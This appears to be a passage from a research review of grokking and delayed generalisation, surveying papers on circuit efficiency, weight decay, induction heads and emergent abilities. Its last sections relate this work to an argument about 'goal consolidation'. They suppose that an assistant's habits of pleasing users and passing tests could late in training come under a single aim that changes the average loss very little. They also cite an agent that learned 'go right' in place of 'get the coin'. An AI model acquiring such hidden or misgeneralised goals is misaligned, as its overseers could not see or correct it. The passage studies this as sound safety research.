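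The main dissent comes from Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*. They trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, its embedding concentrated on a few frequencies and the estimated complexity of its weights dropped sharply. They call this a "discontinuous leap", which seems too strong. They compared the network's structure at steps 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, and a change spread over several thousand steps would look like a leap between two of those checkpoints. They also report that complexity fell continuously while training and test accuracy were flat. Nanda and colleagues saw the same rapid concentration on a few frequencies during cleanup, so it may reflect the removal of the old solution more than the arrival of the new one.

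Cleanup can also continue long after the jump. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, tracked the effective rank of the embedding, which is roughly the number of independent directions it uses. In simple networks, the rank kept falling for at least 10,000 steps after they generalised, ending at a third to a fifth of its value at the jump. Two settings had similar ranks at the jump, about 46 and 48, but one later fell to about 12 while the other, which never fully generalised, stayed near 42.

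Truong also found that the timing depends on the architecture. In one transformer, 87% of the compression was complete by the jump. Adding layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales a network's internal activity, reduced that to 25%. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied had no layer normalisation, so cleanup may have finished unusually soon after its jump.

### Do progress measures explain grokking?

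A change that comes before the jump does not necessarily cause it. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) examined a measure of synchronisation between parts of a network, which tends to rise before grokking. But in all 179 runs that grokked, the network had memorised its training set beforehand, and in every task memorisation came earlier on average than synchronisation. Any quantity that changes while a network fits its training data will also change before grokking. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) makes the same point about falling rank, and argues that only interventions can show cause.

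Restricted and excluded loss do better on this count, because both delete part of the computation and measure the effect. But they still rely on hindsight. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. At epoch 5,000, nobody could have computed this restricted loss without first guessing which five frequencies to keep. As a partial remedy, Nanda and colleagues suggest computing excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies separately and taking the highest. That still requires knowing that the network will use frequencies, and it doesn't predict when the jump will happen.

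Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, argue that these measures track grokking without explaining it. In their account, weight decay makes the embeddings of the numbers more uniform, and the network can then answer a new pair only if the training set contains sufficiently similar pairs. They tested this on arithmetic modulo 97 by choosing which pairs to withhold. Networks trained on a random 30% of the table reached 100% accuracy. When the training set omitted a square block of pairs about 30 numbers wide, accuracy peaked at 99%, and with a block about 60 wide it peaked at 57%. Omitting a strip of about 67 whole rows prevented grokking altogether.

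This shows that the location of the gaps in the training data matters, which experiments with randomly chosen pairs would miss. The explanation is less convincing. At frequency 52 modulo 113, consecutive numbers are 166 degrees apart, almost on opposite sides of the circle, so it is hard to see how closeness between them could make that frequency useful. Gu and colleagues also propose a progress measure, the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers. It followed held-out loss closely in one-layer networks, but in deeper ones it kept falling while accuracy rose and fell.

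*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) identifies another gap. Ablations are strong evidence about what the finished circuit does, but training doesn't have to produce waves just because they can represent modular addition. The account of growing frequencies by He and colleagues fills part of this gap, although it describes the weights in terms of frequencies from the start.

The role of weight decay is also less settled than the three phases suggest. The one-layer transformer grokked only with weight decay or some other form of regularisation (methods that discourage overfitting). But *To Grok Grokking* (2026) notes that Andrey Gromov's two-layer networks grokked on modular arithmetic without any regularisation. Cleanup by weight decay is a well-supported account of how Nanda and colleagues' network grokked, but it can't explain every case of grokking.

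## Why does the general solution come late, and why does it win?

A network that gets every training example right can still lower its loss by giving the right answers higher probability. Once the right answer has the highest score, doubling all the scores raises its probability. But larger scores usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah et al., 2023) argues that this conflict eventually causes the general solution to replace the memorising one.

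"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" calls one circuit more efficient than another if it gives equally confident answers on the training data with a smaller parameter norm. Suppose the memorising circuit needs twice the norm of the general one. Gradient descent can then strengthen the general circuit a little and weaken the memorising circuit to match. This changes the answers to new examples but not those on the training set, and it lowers the weight-decay penalty, so training keeps moving in that direction.

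Efficiency explains why the general circuit wins. But if it formed as fast as the memorizing circuit, it would lead from the start, so explaining the delay also requires assuming that the general circuit takes longer to learn.

### A simulation with two circuits

Varma and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation of only two fixed lookup tables. Both tables give the right answers on training examples. On new examples, the general table is still right, but the memorising table gives wrong answers with high confidence. Gradient descent can change only how strongly each table contributes to the final answer. At full strength, the general table has a parameter norm of 1 and the memorising table a norm of 2. The starting values make the general table's contribution grow much more slowly.

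This produced the familiar curves. The memorising table grew first, the general table began to grow noticeably around step 2,500, and it then largely took over while the total norm fell. The team next changed one ingredient at a time:

| Setting | What happened |
|---|---|
| General table more efficient and slower to learn | Held-out loss fell late |
| General table less efficient (norm 4 instead of 1) | General table never grew, and held-out loss stayed high |
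| Both tables equally fast to learn | Held-out loss fell together with training loss |

The remaining ingredient is that one solution generalises and the other doesn't. No separate run is needed to show that this is necessary. Without a general table, held-out loss could never fall, and if the memorising table were also right on new examples, there would be no delay. All three ingredients are therefore necessary in the simulation. Varma and colleagues claim only that the ingredients are sufficient, and a real network might generalise late for some other reason.

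The memorising solution can remain alongside the general one. A theorem in the paper implies that, with the simulation's settings, loss is lowest when the general table is eight times as strong as the memorising one. In models where doubling every weight multiplies the output by at least four, the same theorem implies that loss is lowest when only the more efficient circuit is used.

A real transformer followed a similar course in a randomly chosen run. Training accuracy was perfect by step 200, when the parameter norm was at its peak. By step 1,500 the general circuit contributed more to the right answer than the memorising circuit, but held-out loss only started to fall around step 3,500. The method for separating the two contributions is rough and tends to overestimate the general circuit's share, so that circuit may have overtaken the memorising one later than step 1,500.

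### How smooth growth can look like a jump

In the simulation, each table's strength is the product of two weights. Varma and colleagues took this approach from Jermyn and Shlegeris, who had used it to study circuits with several parts. Each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other, so the table strengthens slowly at first and then faster, as Nanda and Lieberum expected of such circuits.

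Suppose the two weights start at 0 and 0.01 and the gradient on their product is a constant *g*. After time *t* they are 0.01 sinh(*gt*) and 0.01 cosh(*gt*), which makes the circuit's strength 0.00005 sinh(2*gt*). Sinh and cosh are functions that soon grow almost exponentially. If growth stops at a strength of 1, the time divides up like this:

| Strength reached | Share of the total time used |
|---|---|
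| 0.01 | 57% |
| 0.1 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 93% |
| 1 | 100% |

The first tenth of the growth takes about 78% of the time and the last half takes less than 7%. Someone watching only the strength would see a long flat stretch and then a sudden jump, although the same rule applies at every step. If the second weight started at 1 instead of 0.01, the whole process would take about a seventh as long. This example holds the gradient constant, but in real training it shrinks once the memorising circuit has fitted the data, which makes the slow part even slower.

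Scoring by accuracy can make the curve even steeper, as in Zhao's example. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) add in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* that many held-out answers may become correct together because they need the general circuit to reach about the same strength.

### The critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues also explain why the general circuit should be more efficient. A memorising circuit has to store something extra for nearly every new training example. A circuit that computes the rule already gets the new example right, so it doesn't have to change.

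Suppose, for illustration, that the rule needs 400 units of parameter norm and memorising needs 0.5 units per example. Memorising 600 examples takes 300 units, which is less than the rule needs, but memorising 1,000 takes 500. The two are equal at 800 examples, which is the critical dataset size. Below that size, training doesn't favour switching from memorising to the rule, however long it lasts. This is much like orthonormal's condition for a planner to replace a memorised policy, except that his condition compares description length instead of parameter norm.

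The illustration also shows why the strength of weight decay shouldn't move the crossing point. Doubling weight decay doubles the penalty on both solutions, so the penalties are still equal at 800 examples. Some weight decay has to be present, and its strength can affect how long the change takes.

To measure how large a norm each kind of circuit needs, the team trained networks that used only one kind. They trained the memorisers on random answers, which follow no rule. For networks that used the rule, they trained on large parts of the addition table and checked that over 95% of the size of the scores came from the trigonometric circuit. To give equally confident answers, the memorisers needed a larger norm as the dataset grew, but the other networks did not. The required norm varied a lot between random starts, though, so the critical dataset size differs from one network to another.

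Two new effects followed from this explanation. Varma and colleagues call the first ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs of the addition table modulo 113, then continued training on a subset of between 390 and 1,494 pairs. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the removed pairs fell close to zero, while accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed at 100%. This differs from the forgetting that often happens when networks train on new material, because the subset contained only pairs the networks had already seen. As predicted, accuracy on the removed pairs collapsed at almost the same subset size for every strength of weight decay. Similar tests on other arithmetic and permutation tasks mostly gave the same result.

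In semi-grokking, a network generalises late but only partly, because the two circuits are about equally efficient. The team trained 200 networks, each on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs. At least 6 clearly ended at middling accuracy, and the one they show reached 83%. Many others stalled partway for a time. One network, trained on 1,532 pairs, rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then reached 100%.

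Ungrokking is stronger evidence than semi-grokking because the theory predicted where ungrokking should happen and what should not affect it. For semi-grokking, the theory also allowed a different outcome, in which one circuit takes over completely. The critical size also differed between the two experiments. Accuracy of about 70% occurred with roughly 2,000 pairs in a network trained from scratch, but with only 800 to 1,000 in networks that had already grokked. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting point affects which circuits training finds.

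The pauses at middling accuracy suggest that grokking need not be abrupt. Varma and colleagues suspect that these networks found one general circuit, then a more efficient one that took longer to learn. They say that a sharp change requires that no circuits fall between the slow, general ones and the fast, memorising ones. With enough intermediate circuits, the same pressure towards efficiency could produce gradual improvement.

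### Grokking without weight decay

The efficiency account relies on weight decay, but Gromov (2023) found that networks can grok without it. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues found the same in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023). They trained a small network on 90% of the pairs in addition modulo 23, using plain gradient descent and no regularisation, and it grokked while its parameter norm rose. Varma and colleagues accept that such cases make their explanation incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits, which would explain why grokking becomes slower without weight decay but doesn't always vanish.

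Kumar and colleagues instead propose that grokking occurs when a network fits its training data before it learns useful features. Features are the quantities that the network's inner layers compute from the input. In their account, training is "lazy" at first, meaning that the weights move so little that the features stay almost as they were at the random start, and the network fits the data by recombining them. Training later becomes "rich", meaning that the features themselves change to suit the task. With no weight decay, the small remaining training loss has to drive this change.

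In their simplest example, a network must learn the square of one particular combination of its inputs. Its initial features are better suited to linear relationships, so it first fits the training set with a linear function, and held-out loss rises. Later its weights line up with the right combination, and held-out loss falls. If each example has *D* numbers, generalising takes on the order of *D*² examples with fixed features, but only on the order of *D* with learned features. For *D* = 100, that is roughly 10,000 against 100, ignoring constants. A network trained on 1,000 examples could then generalise, but only after learning new features.

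To test this, Kumar and colleagues multiplied the network's output by an adjustable number. When the number is large, tiny changes to the weights can fit the data, so the features hardly change. Raising the number lengthened the delay, and lowering it made grokking disappear. It had the same effect in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, which did use weight decay. Late feature learning is therefore a good explanation of the delay in both kinds of network. It explains less precisely why the later features generalise, and Kumar and colleagues do not work out how much data or time the change requires.

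### Does the parameter norm matter?

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark argue in their 2022 paper *Omnigrok* that networks generalise when their parameter norm is in a moderate range. A network that starts with very large weights can memorise quickly, but weight decay then takes a long time to bring the norm down to that range. The paper reports that enlarging the starting weights produced grokking on the MNIST digits, where it doesn't normally appear.

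Kumar and colleagues reinterpret this result, suggesting that the starting norm might matter only because large starting weights make training lazy. They eliminated the delay on MNIST by scaling down the network's output without changing the starting norm.

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, experimented with controlling the norm. They first trained small networks on addition modulo 59 without controlling the norm, which was about 55 when the networks generalised. They then trained identical copies and, once these had memorised the data, rescaled all the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value.

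| Norm held at | Median steps to generalise |
|---|---|
| 85% of the recorded value | 1,492 |
| 100% | 4,077 |
| 115% | 13,426 |
| 130% | 27,925 |

The networks generalised at all of these values, so they did not need to reach a norm of 55. But a higher norm made them generalise much more slowly, and over most of the range each extra 10% roughly doubled the time. With a limit of 20,000 steps, the networks in the last row would have seemed unable to grok. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect, because training soon brought the norm back.

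This fits the efficiency account reasonably well. Even with the total norm fixed, a network can lower its loss by shifting some of that norm from memorising to the rule. But the result doesn't carry over to every architecture. In a transformer with layer normalisation, many of the weights can grow or shrink without changing the output, and holding one group of weights at a high norm delayed grokking by at most about a factor of two.

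*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) gives a more mundane reason why weight decay often seems essential. Networks turn scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so in the common 32-bit format, a wrong answer's term is too small to change the total if its score is about 17 points below the right answer's. When this happens with every wrong answer, the computed loss is exactly zero, and the part of the gradient that comes from the right answer disappears. The network then stops learning, sometimes before it has made any progress on new examples.

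Scores get this large because, once training accuracy is perfect, the gradient points mostly towards scaling them all up, which lowers the loss without changing any answer. When Prieto and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that grows more slowly, networks that had been stuck at chance grokked without regularisation, even as their norm rose substantially. When they instead removed the part of the gradient that only scales up the scores, the networks generalised quickly, with no long period of overfitting.

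Weight decay may therefore both favour the general circuit and keep the scores small enough for training to continue. If a network doesn't grok when weight decay is switched off, that result alone doesn't show which effect mattered.

### How long is the delay?

Several papers from 2026 try to turn these explanations into formulas. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derive this one for training with weight decay:

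delay ∝ log(*V*₁ / *V*₂) / (learning rate × weight decay)

Here *V*₁ is the squared norm when the network has memorised its data and *V*₂ is the squared norm after it generalises. The logarithm appears because weight decay removes the same fraction of each weight at every step. Shrinking from 8 to 1 takes three halvings and from 16 to 1 takes four, so doubling the starting value adds only one halving.

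Their experiments also show where the formula stops applying. On addition modulo 97, the average time to generalise fell from 12,700 steps to 2,100 as they raised weight decay from 0.1 to 1. With weight decay of 0.01, no network generalised within 15,000 steps. At 2, only 3 out of 10 did, and at 5 none did, because such strong weight decay kept the networks from first reaching a high-norm memorising solution. They also argue that the norm has to fall for a delay to occur under this kind of training. That claim looks too strong, because networks in the later experiment by an overlapping team generalised late with their norm held fixed.

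Other work supports this dependence on learning rate and weight decay. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) derives it for AdamW, a common training method, and Pracher and colleagues found it in a grid of 7,560 small networks. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports a weaker effect. Across 297 runs that grokked, doubling weight decay cut the time to generalise by about 36% instead of half, and doubling the learning rate cut it by about 29%.

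Even a perfect fit wouldn't settle which explanation is right. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives the same formula for linear models, whose features never change. For example, suppose a linear model has an input that is always zero in the training data. The weight on that input starts at a random value and affects no training answer, so only weight decay changes it. With a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1, the weight halves about every 693 steps. As it shrinks, so do the errors it causes on new examples where the input isn't zero, and the model generalises late without learning anything new.

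Pracher and colleagues get the same timing from feature learning. In the networks they analyse, weight decay always leaves a small error on the training data, even when every answer is correct. The fraction of a pattern that the network still misses is:

*Dλ* / (*Λ* + *Dλ*)

*Λ* measures how easily the current features can express the pattern, *λ* is the rescaled strength of weight decay, and *D* is 2 for a network with one hidden layer. With *λ* = 0.01, the network misses about 2% of a pattern for which *Λ* is 1, but half of one for which *Λ* is 0.02. The leftover error is therefore largest where the features are worst, and this error causes those features to improve. This connects the two main accounts by making weight decay a cause of late feature learning. The derivation treats one pattern at a time and assumes that correcting an error also strengthens the matching feature. Pracher and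 colleagues say that the timing cannot distinguish their explanation from one with fixed features, so the better evidence is their observation that the features kept reorganising after training accuracy had levelled off.

Network size also matters, mostly because larger networks memorise faster. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* estimates how much information each network can store and measures how long it takes to fit random answers. The fitted curve gives about 37 epochs when the answers fill a tenth of the network's capacity and about 3,100 when they fill half. Small networks that had enough room to memorise their training data often generalised immediately, because they learned the rule before they finished memorising.

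Consistent grokking began near the size at which memorising became faster than learning the general solution, although this crossing point overestimated the required size by about 48%. From the fitted curves, the paper also predicted that no network would grok consistently on tables with a modulus above about 168. Five cases occurred above that limit, at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. These results are good evidence for the assumption that the general solution must be slower to learn, but they don't explain why it is slower, which Varma and colleagues also left open.

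### Where the accounts agree and disagree

All these accounts require a network that can fit its training data early without generalising. Making this kind of memorisation harder can remove the delay. When Prieto and colleagues gave each number a short binary code instead of its own separate input, memorising became harder, and training and held-out accuracy rose together.

The accounts also agree that grokking needs an intermediate amount of data, as Nanda noted, and that something must keep changing the weights after the network gets the training examples right. If rounding errors make the gradients vanish, the weights stop changing.

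Explanations of grokking disagree about what drives a network towards the general solution after it has fit the training data. It could be weight decay, a tendency of gradient descent itself, or the small training error that remains, and the cause may differ between networks. Whether a network has to learn new features is also unsettled, since linear models can generalise late without learning any. The parameter norm can clearly change the timing in some networks, but it doesn't have to fall for grokking to occur, because Kumar et al. and Prieto et al. both saw grokking while it rose.

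The most important disagreement for an argument about goals is whether the general solution wins because it is more efficient. The best evidence that it does comes from Varma and colleagues, who studied small networks trained with weight decay on a task with a compact rule. Without weight decay, "more efficient" has no agreed meaning, and a network may change only because its first solution still leaves some error to remove.

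## Does grokking happen when large language models are trained?

Small networks that grok train on the same few thousand examples many times, but large language models see most of their data about once. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text. Pretraining has no long period in which the model repeats examples it has already memorised, so it isn't obvious what could generalise late.

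This doubt isn't decisive. Web text contains a lot of repetition, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) studies training that makes several passes over a limited dataset. But size alone is no reason to expect grokking either. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* found that, on modular arithmetic, the range of network sizes that consistently grok narrows as the arithmetic table grows.

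### Delayed generalisation in OLMoE

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for late generalisation in OLMoE, an openly released language model with 7 billion weights. They took ten evenly spaced checkpoints from its pretraining and studied four domains: mathematics, programming, commonsense questions and organic chemistry. For each domain they drew 10,000 passages from the training data and compared the model's loss on them with its score on a standard test.

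Li and colleagues counted a passage as memorised from the first checkpoint at which its loss was below a threshold and stayed within 0.05 of its final value. They set the threshold separately for each domain, so that 20 to 25% of the passages qualified before the last checkpoint. The raw checkpoints were bad at following instructions, so they gave each one a little extra training before testing it. They also removed the 10% of test questions that the model seemed most likely to have seen already.

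Test scores began to improve steadily only after the model had memorised a certain number of passages, and mathematics and programming required many more than the other two domains. Li and colleagues grouped passages by when the model memorised them and test questions by when it started to answer them reliably, then paired the passage and question groups whose texts were most similar. In the four mathematics pairs they show, accuracy rose sharply after the training loss had flattened, and the delay was longer for passages memorised later. They call this local grokking, because different parts of the data go through it at different times.

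They also looked for a change inside the model. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The router's choices are a partial record of how the model processes a passage, and the team measured two things about them:

- Pathway distance compares the experts that two passages use. Suppose one passage mainly uses experts 3, 8 and 5 in three successive layers, and another uses 3, 2 and 5. One substitution turns the first list into the second, so the distance is 1.
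- Pathway consistency measures how similar the experts chosen in one layer are to those chosen in the next, judging each expert by the router's weights for it.

After the model had memorised a group of passages, its loss on them stayed flat, but the distance between them fell and their consistency rose. The distance between mathematics passages and programming passages did not steadily decline, which suggests that the model was learning to share computation within a domain. A model with 55 million weights showed the same two trends.

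Both measures tracked test scores closely, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.98 for distance and between 0.92 and 0.99 for consistency. These figures are less impressive than they look, because any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate. Li and colleagues also used only the checkpoints after scores had started to rise. One rank correlation that recurs in their results, 0.9487, is exactly what four checkpoints would give if they were in perfect order apart from one tie.

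### Is this grokking?

Power and colleagues compared training examples with held-out examples of the same task. Li and colleagues compare the loss on web text with scores on separate tests, measured after extra training. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object that this extra training makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the pattern. They also object that Li and colleagues' definition of grokking uses no held-out split of the training data.

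"Memorised" also means something much weaker here. Li and colleagues used loss thresholds between 1.5 and 2 in their checks on the chemistry passages. With the usual natural logarithms, a loss of 2 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%, whereas a model that had memorised the passage word for word would give it close to 100%. A passage could count as memorised before the model had trained on it, if similar text had made it easy to predict. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work might have called this generalisation. The delay they found may therefore be between two kinds of generalisation, first predicting new text on a subject and later answering questions about it.

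The sharp rise in accuracy is weak evidence that the model improved suddenly. The analysis centres on questions that the model ended up answering consistently, and it groups them by the checkpoint at which they became reliable, so each group's accuracy is bound to jump there. The checkpoints are also roughly 120,000 training steps apart, so a gradual improvement over 100,000 steps could fit between two of them and look sudden. The delays are somewhat better supported, but the team concentrated on passages memorised early, which leave the most time for a related test group to improve afterwards. The firmest result is the continuing change in routing, an example of hidden progress.

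Muckatira and colleagues ran a test closer to the original definition of grokking. They trained models with 35 to 130 million weights and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. At each checkpoint, they checked whether the model gave a grammatical sentence ("Raymond is selling this sketch") a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one ("Raymond is selling this sketches"). They treated a pair as training data if its key phrase ("this sketch" or "this sketches") occurred word for word in the training text, and as held-out data if not.

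On five kinds of grammar, the main model reached 80% accuracy on the first group 100 to 900 steps before it did on the second. Random splits of the same sizes did not reproduce this lag. But phrases that occur in the training text probably also contain more common words, which could make those pairs easier without any memorisation. A pair also counted as training data if its phrase appeared at any time in the 2,000 steps, even if that was after the model had started getting it right. The five kinds were selected from 67 sets of sentence pairs, mostly by excluding those that the model learned too early or never learned well. A sixth that met the selection criteria showed no lag. This is reasonable evidence that some grammar generalises hundreds of steps late, but this delay is far shorter than the one in the division run.

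### Induction heads

The best-known sudden change in language models is the formation of induction heads, and it doesn't involve memorising first. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 transformers at Anthropic with up to 13 billion weights. No model saw the same training data twice. Each attention layer in a transformer has several heads, which move information between tokens. An induction head continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.

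Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model reaches "Mrs" again. A head in an earlier layer has already stored, at the position of "Dursley", the fact that "Mrs" came before it. The induction head, in a later layer, attends to positions with that information and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. The same rule works for any pair of tokens, so the model doesn't need to have memorised the name. But when Olsson and colleagues tested the opening of a Harry Potter book, the prediction of the first "Mrs Potter" got worse once induction heads had formed, because the model now gave "Dursley" a higher probability after "Mrs".

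The team measured the effect by comparing the loss on the 50th token of a passage with the loss on the 500th, where the model has more context to use. The advantage of the later token was below 0.15 for the first 2.5 billion tokens of training. It rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion tokens and stayed there. During the same period, induction heads formed and the overall loss curve had a visible bump. For the large models, this period came perhaps 1 to 2% of the way through training.

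Interventions on small models suggest that induction heads caused the improvement. Ordinary one-layer transformers never showed it, because the circuit needs two heads in successive layers. After a modification that let a single head use the preceding token, one-layer models improved too, and two-layer models improved earlier. Removing induction heads from small models that had only attention layers eliminated almost all of the effect. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlations. They also had much less detail about timing, because they saved only about 15 snapshots of each large model, at intervals that doubled, compared with 200 of each small one. In most of the large models, only one snapshot fell inside the window.

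Olsson and colleagues considered grokking the closest parallel to the formation of induction heads, because both happen suddenly during training. Some researchers who study how structure develops in networks think induction heads are the more typical case. They form in ordinary pretraining, in models of many sizes, without a small training set or carefully chosen settings. They are therefore a better precedent for a new circuit that quickly changes a large model's behaviour, but a poor one for a change that comes long after the model has apparently finished learning.

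*Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) disagrees with this separation. It reports that three models trained with different amounts of text per update all learned to copy from context after about 38,000 updates, even though they had seen different total amounts of text by then. Dropout, which discourages overfitting, made copying appear earlier. Both results resemble grokking, but neither shows that the models memorised the text first, and a skill could depend on the number of updates simply because gradient descent builds it slowly.

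The number of induction heads that form also depends on whether the model has another way to copy. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gave models with 1.7 billion weights a built-in copying component. In one test, these models had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and copied better. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) tries to forecast when the heads will appear.

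### Sudden drops in a single pass

In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition and graph search, in 18,544 runs. No run repeated its training examples. On six of the tasks, the best achievable loss barely moved over a wide range of computing budgets and then fell abruptly. Individual training runs showed similar drops. The team reports no transition from memorising to generalising in this setting.

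The network made hidden progress before the loss fell, though. Simple classifiers could already read intermediate results, such as the digit to carry in addition, from its internal activity. Deleting the carry information from successful networks lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points on 16-bit addition and 75 points on 64-bit addition. Not everything the classifiers found was useful, since deleting the information about one of the input digits made no difference on 16-bit addition.

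Nanda and Lieberum had seen a similar separation in small networks. On several tasks, held-out loss dropped suddenly however much data they used, but grokking occurred only with limited data and strong regularisation. In large models, sudden improvement and hidden progress are therefore much more plausible than a long delay before generalisation.

### Can many jumps make a smooth curve?

The average loss of a large language model usually falls smoothly, but Nanda and Lieberum speculated that the smooth curve is the average of many small jumps. When they trained a network to add five-digit numbers, each digit of the answer had its own sudden improvement.

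*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a mathematical model. The model assumes that prediction depends on many separate skills, which a network either has or lacks, and that the network learns the most frequently used skills first. If the share of examples that need skill *k* is proportional to 1/*k*^(*α* + 1), the loss still to be removed after learning *n* skills is roughly proportional to 1/*n*^*α*. This is a smooth power law, much like the curves researchers observe.

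For example, let *α* be 1, so that skill 2 is needed a quarter as often as skill 1. Suppose the network learns skill 1 at step 1,000, and that the time needed for each skill is inversely proportional to how often it is used:

| Skill just learned | Training step | Drop in average loss | Loss still to be removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 61% | 39% |
| 2 | 4,000 | 15% | 24% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.6% | 5.8% |
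| 100 | 10,000,000 | 0.006% | 0.6% |

The percentages are shares of the loss that the skills can remove. When the network learns skill 100, it goes from complete failure to complete success on the examples that need that skill, but the average loss changes by less than one part in ten thousand, so someone watching only the average would miss the change.

Michaud and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a network that learned 500 small tasks of different frequencies. Loss on each task dropped after a plateau, at different times for different tasks, while the total loss fell smoothly. The pattern was less clear in the language models they tested, which came from the Pythia family and had 19 million to 6.4 billion weights by their count. Loss on some tokens fell sharply at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest this is because most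 predictions use several skills, but they admit that the underlying learning might be gradual. Some of the sharp drops could also be noise, since they had only one run of each size.

More recent work also finds sudden improvements that a smooth average loss hides. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes how Kangaslahti and colleagues found them by splitting a language model's loss into groups of examples. It adds that a jump on one task may come from a single reusable computation or from several partial ones learned together. Sudden improvement therefore doesn't show that one new circuit has appeared.

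### Which jumps survive a change of score?

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many reported jumps come from how researchers score models. Suppose a question has a ten-token answer and the model earns a point only if every token is right. If it gets each token right with probability 0.5, it answers about 0.1% of questions correctly. At 0.8 the figure is 11%, at 0.9 it is 35%, and at 0.99 it is 90%. The score seems to rise suddenly even though the model has been improving steadily at each token. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), the three accepted that some real discontinuities could exist.

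The objection is strong against comparisons of finished models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a re-analysis of 1,186 models on six public benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed the sharp transition associated with emergent abilities. But a single model could still change suddenly during training, which comparisons between finished models would not show.

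Some findings hold up under continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints on two sets of exam questions, measuring both accuracy and the probability of the right answer. By either score, performance began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a certain level. This is good evidence that the improvement started late, but it doesn't show that it was fast. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared networks that had learned addition from different random starts. Even when scored by their worst loss on any token, the networks fell into two clusters instead of spreading out evenly, so the split between success and failure did not come only from a threshold in the scoring.

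The evidence for a sudden change is strongest for induction heads, and includes a continuous loss, a bump in the overall curve and a circuit that researchers can remove. Naidu and colleagues also found drops in the loss itself. In the grammar experiments, the difference in log-probability between the two sentences mostly rose over the same period as accuracy, so the improvement was real, though not necessarily sudden. The evidence is weakest for the leaps in OLMoE, because Li and colleagues scored each answer and then grouped questions by when the model began to answer them reliably.

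### One transition or many?

Suppose the assistant's dispositions generalised as Li and colleagues describe. Its habit of pleasing users might extend to new kinds of conversation at one point in training, its habit of finishing tasks at another, and its habit of passing tests much later. Even if each change were sudden, the assistant would still end up with three separate habits. A series of local transitions produces goal consolidation only if the habits also come to depend on the same aim.

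The model of Michaud and colleagues suggests that this could look like a single event if the behaviour depends on one new skill, or on several that the network learns at about the same time. If the network learns the skills far apart, the behaviour changes gradually. Induction heads show that one circuit can quickly alter predictions across almost any text. But copying is useful nearly everywhere, so the network learns it early and the change is visible in the average loss. A single aim might add very little to what the three habits already achieve. The network would then learn it late, like skill 100 in the table, with barely any effect on the average loss, and the aim could still take over the habits one at a time.

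## How does acquiring a goal differ from learning modular addition?

The argument for goal consolidation has three premises: many separate dispositions can fit the training data, a single objective could fit it equally well, and training favours the single objective because it is more efficient. All three hold for the networks that grokked modular addition, if we treat stored answers as the dispositions and the addition rule as the objective. But goals differ from sums in ways that make each premise less certain for goals.

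| Condition | Modular addition | A single goal |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Every input has one right answer | Several goals can earn the same reward and differ only in new situations |
| Location | One circuit handles every input | Each disposition may depend on many circuits |
| Cost | With enough data, the rule needs a smaller parameter norm than stored answers | A goal may be short to state but take more planning to pursue |
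| Partial progress | A weak version of the circuit already helps | A slightly broader goal may earn nothing extra |
| Training process | Examples and answers stay fixed | Data and reward can keep changing |

### Several goals can fit the same training

A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* describes an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of to collect the coin. Both goals earn full reward in training and on new levels with the coin in its usual place, so an agent that switched from one to the other would show no jump in reward on an ordinary held-out test.

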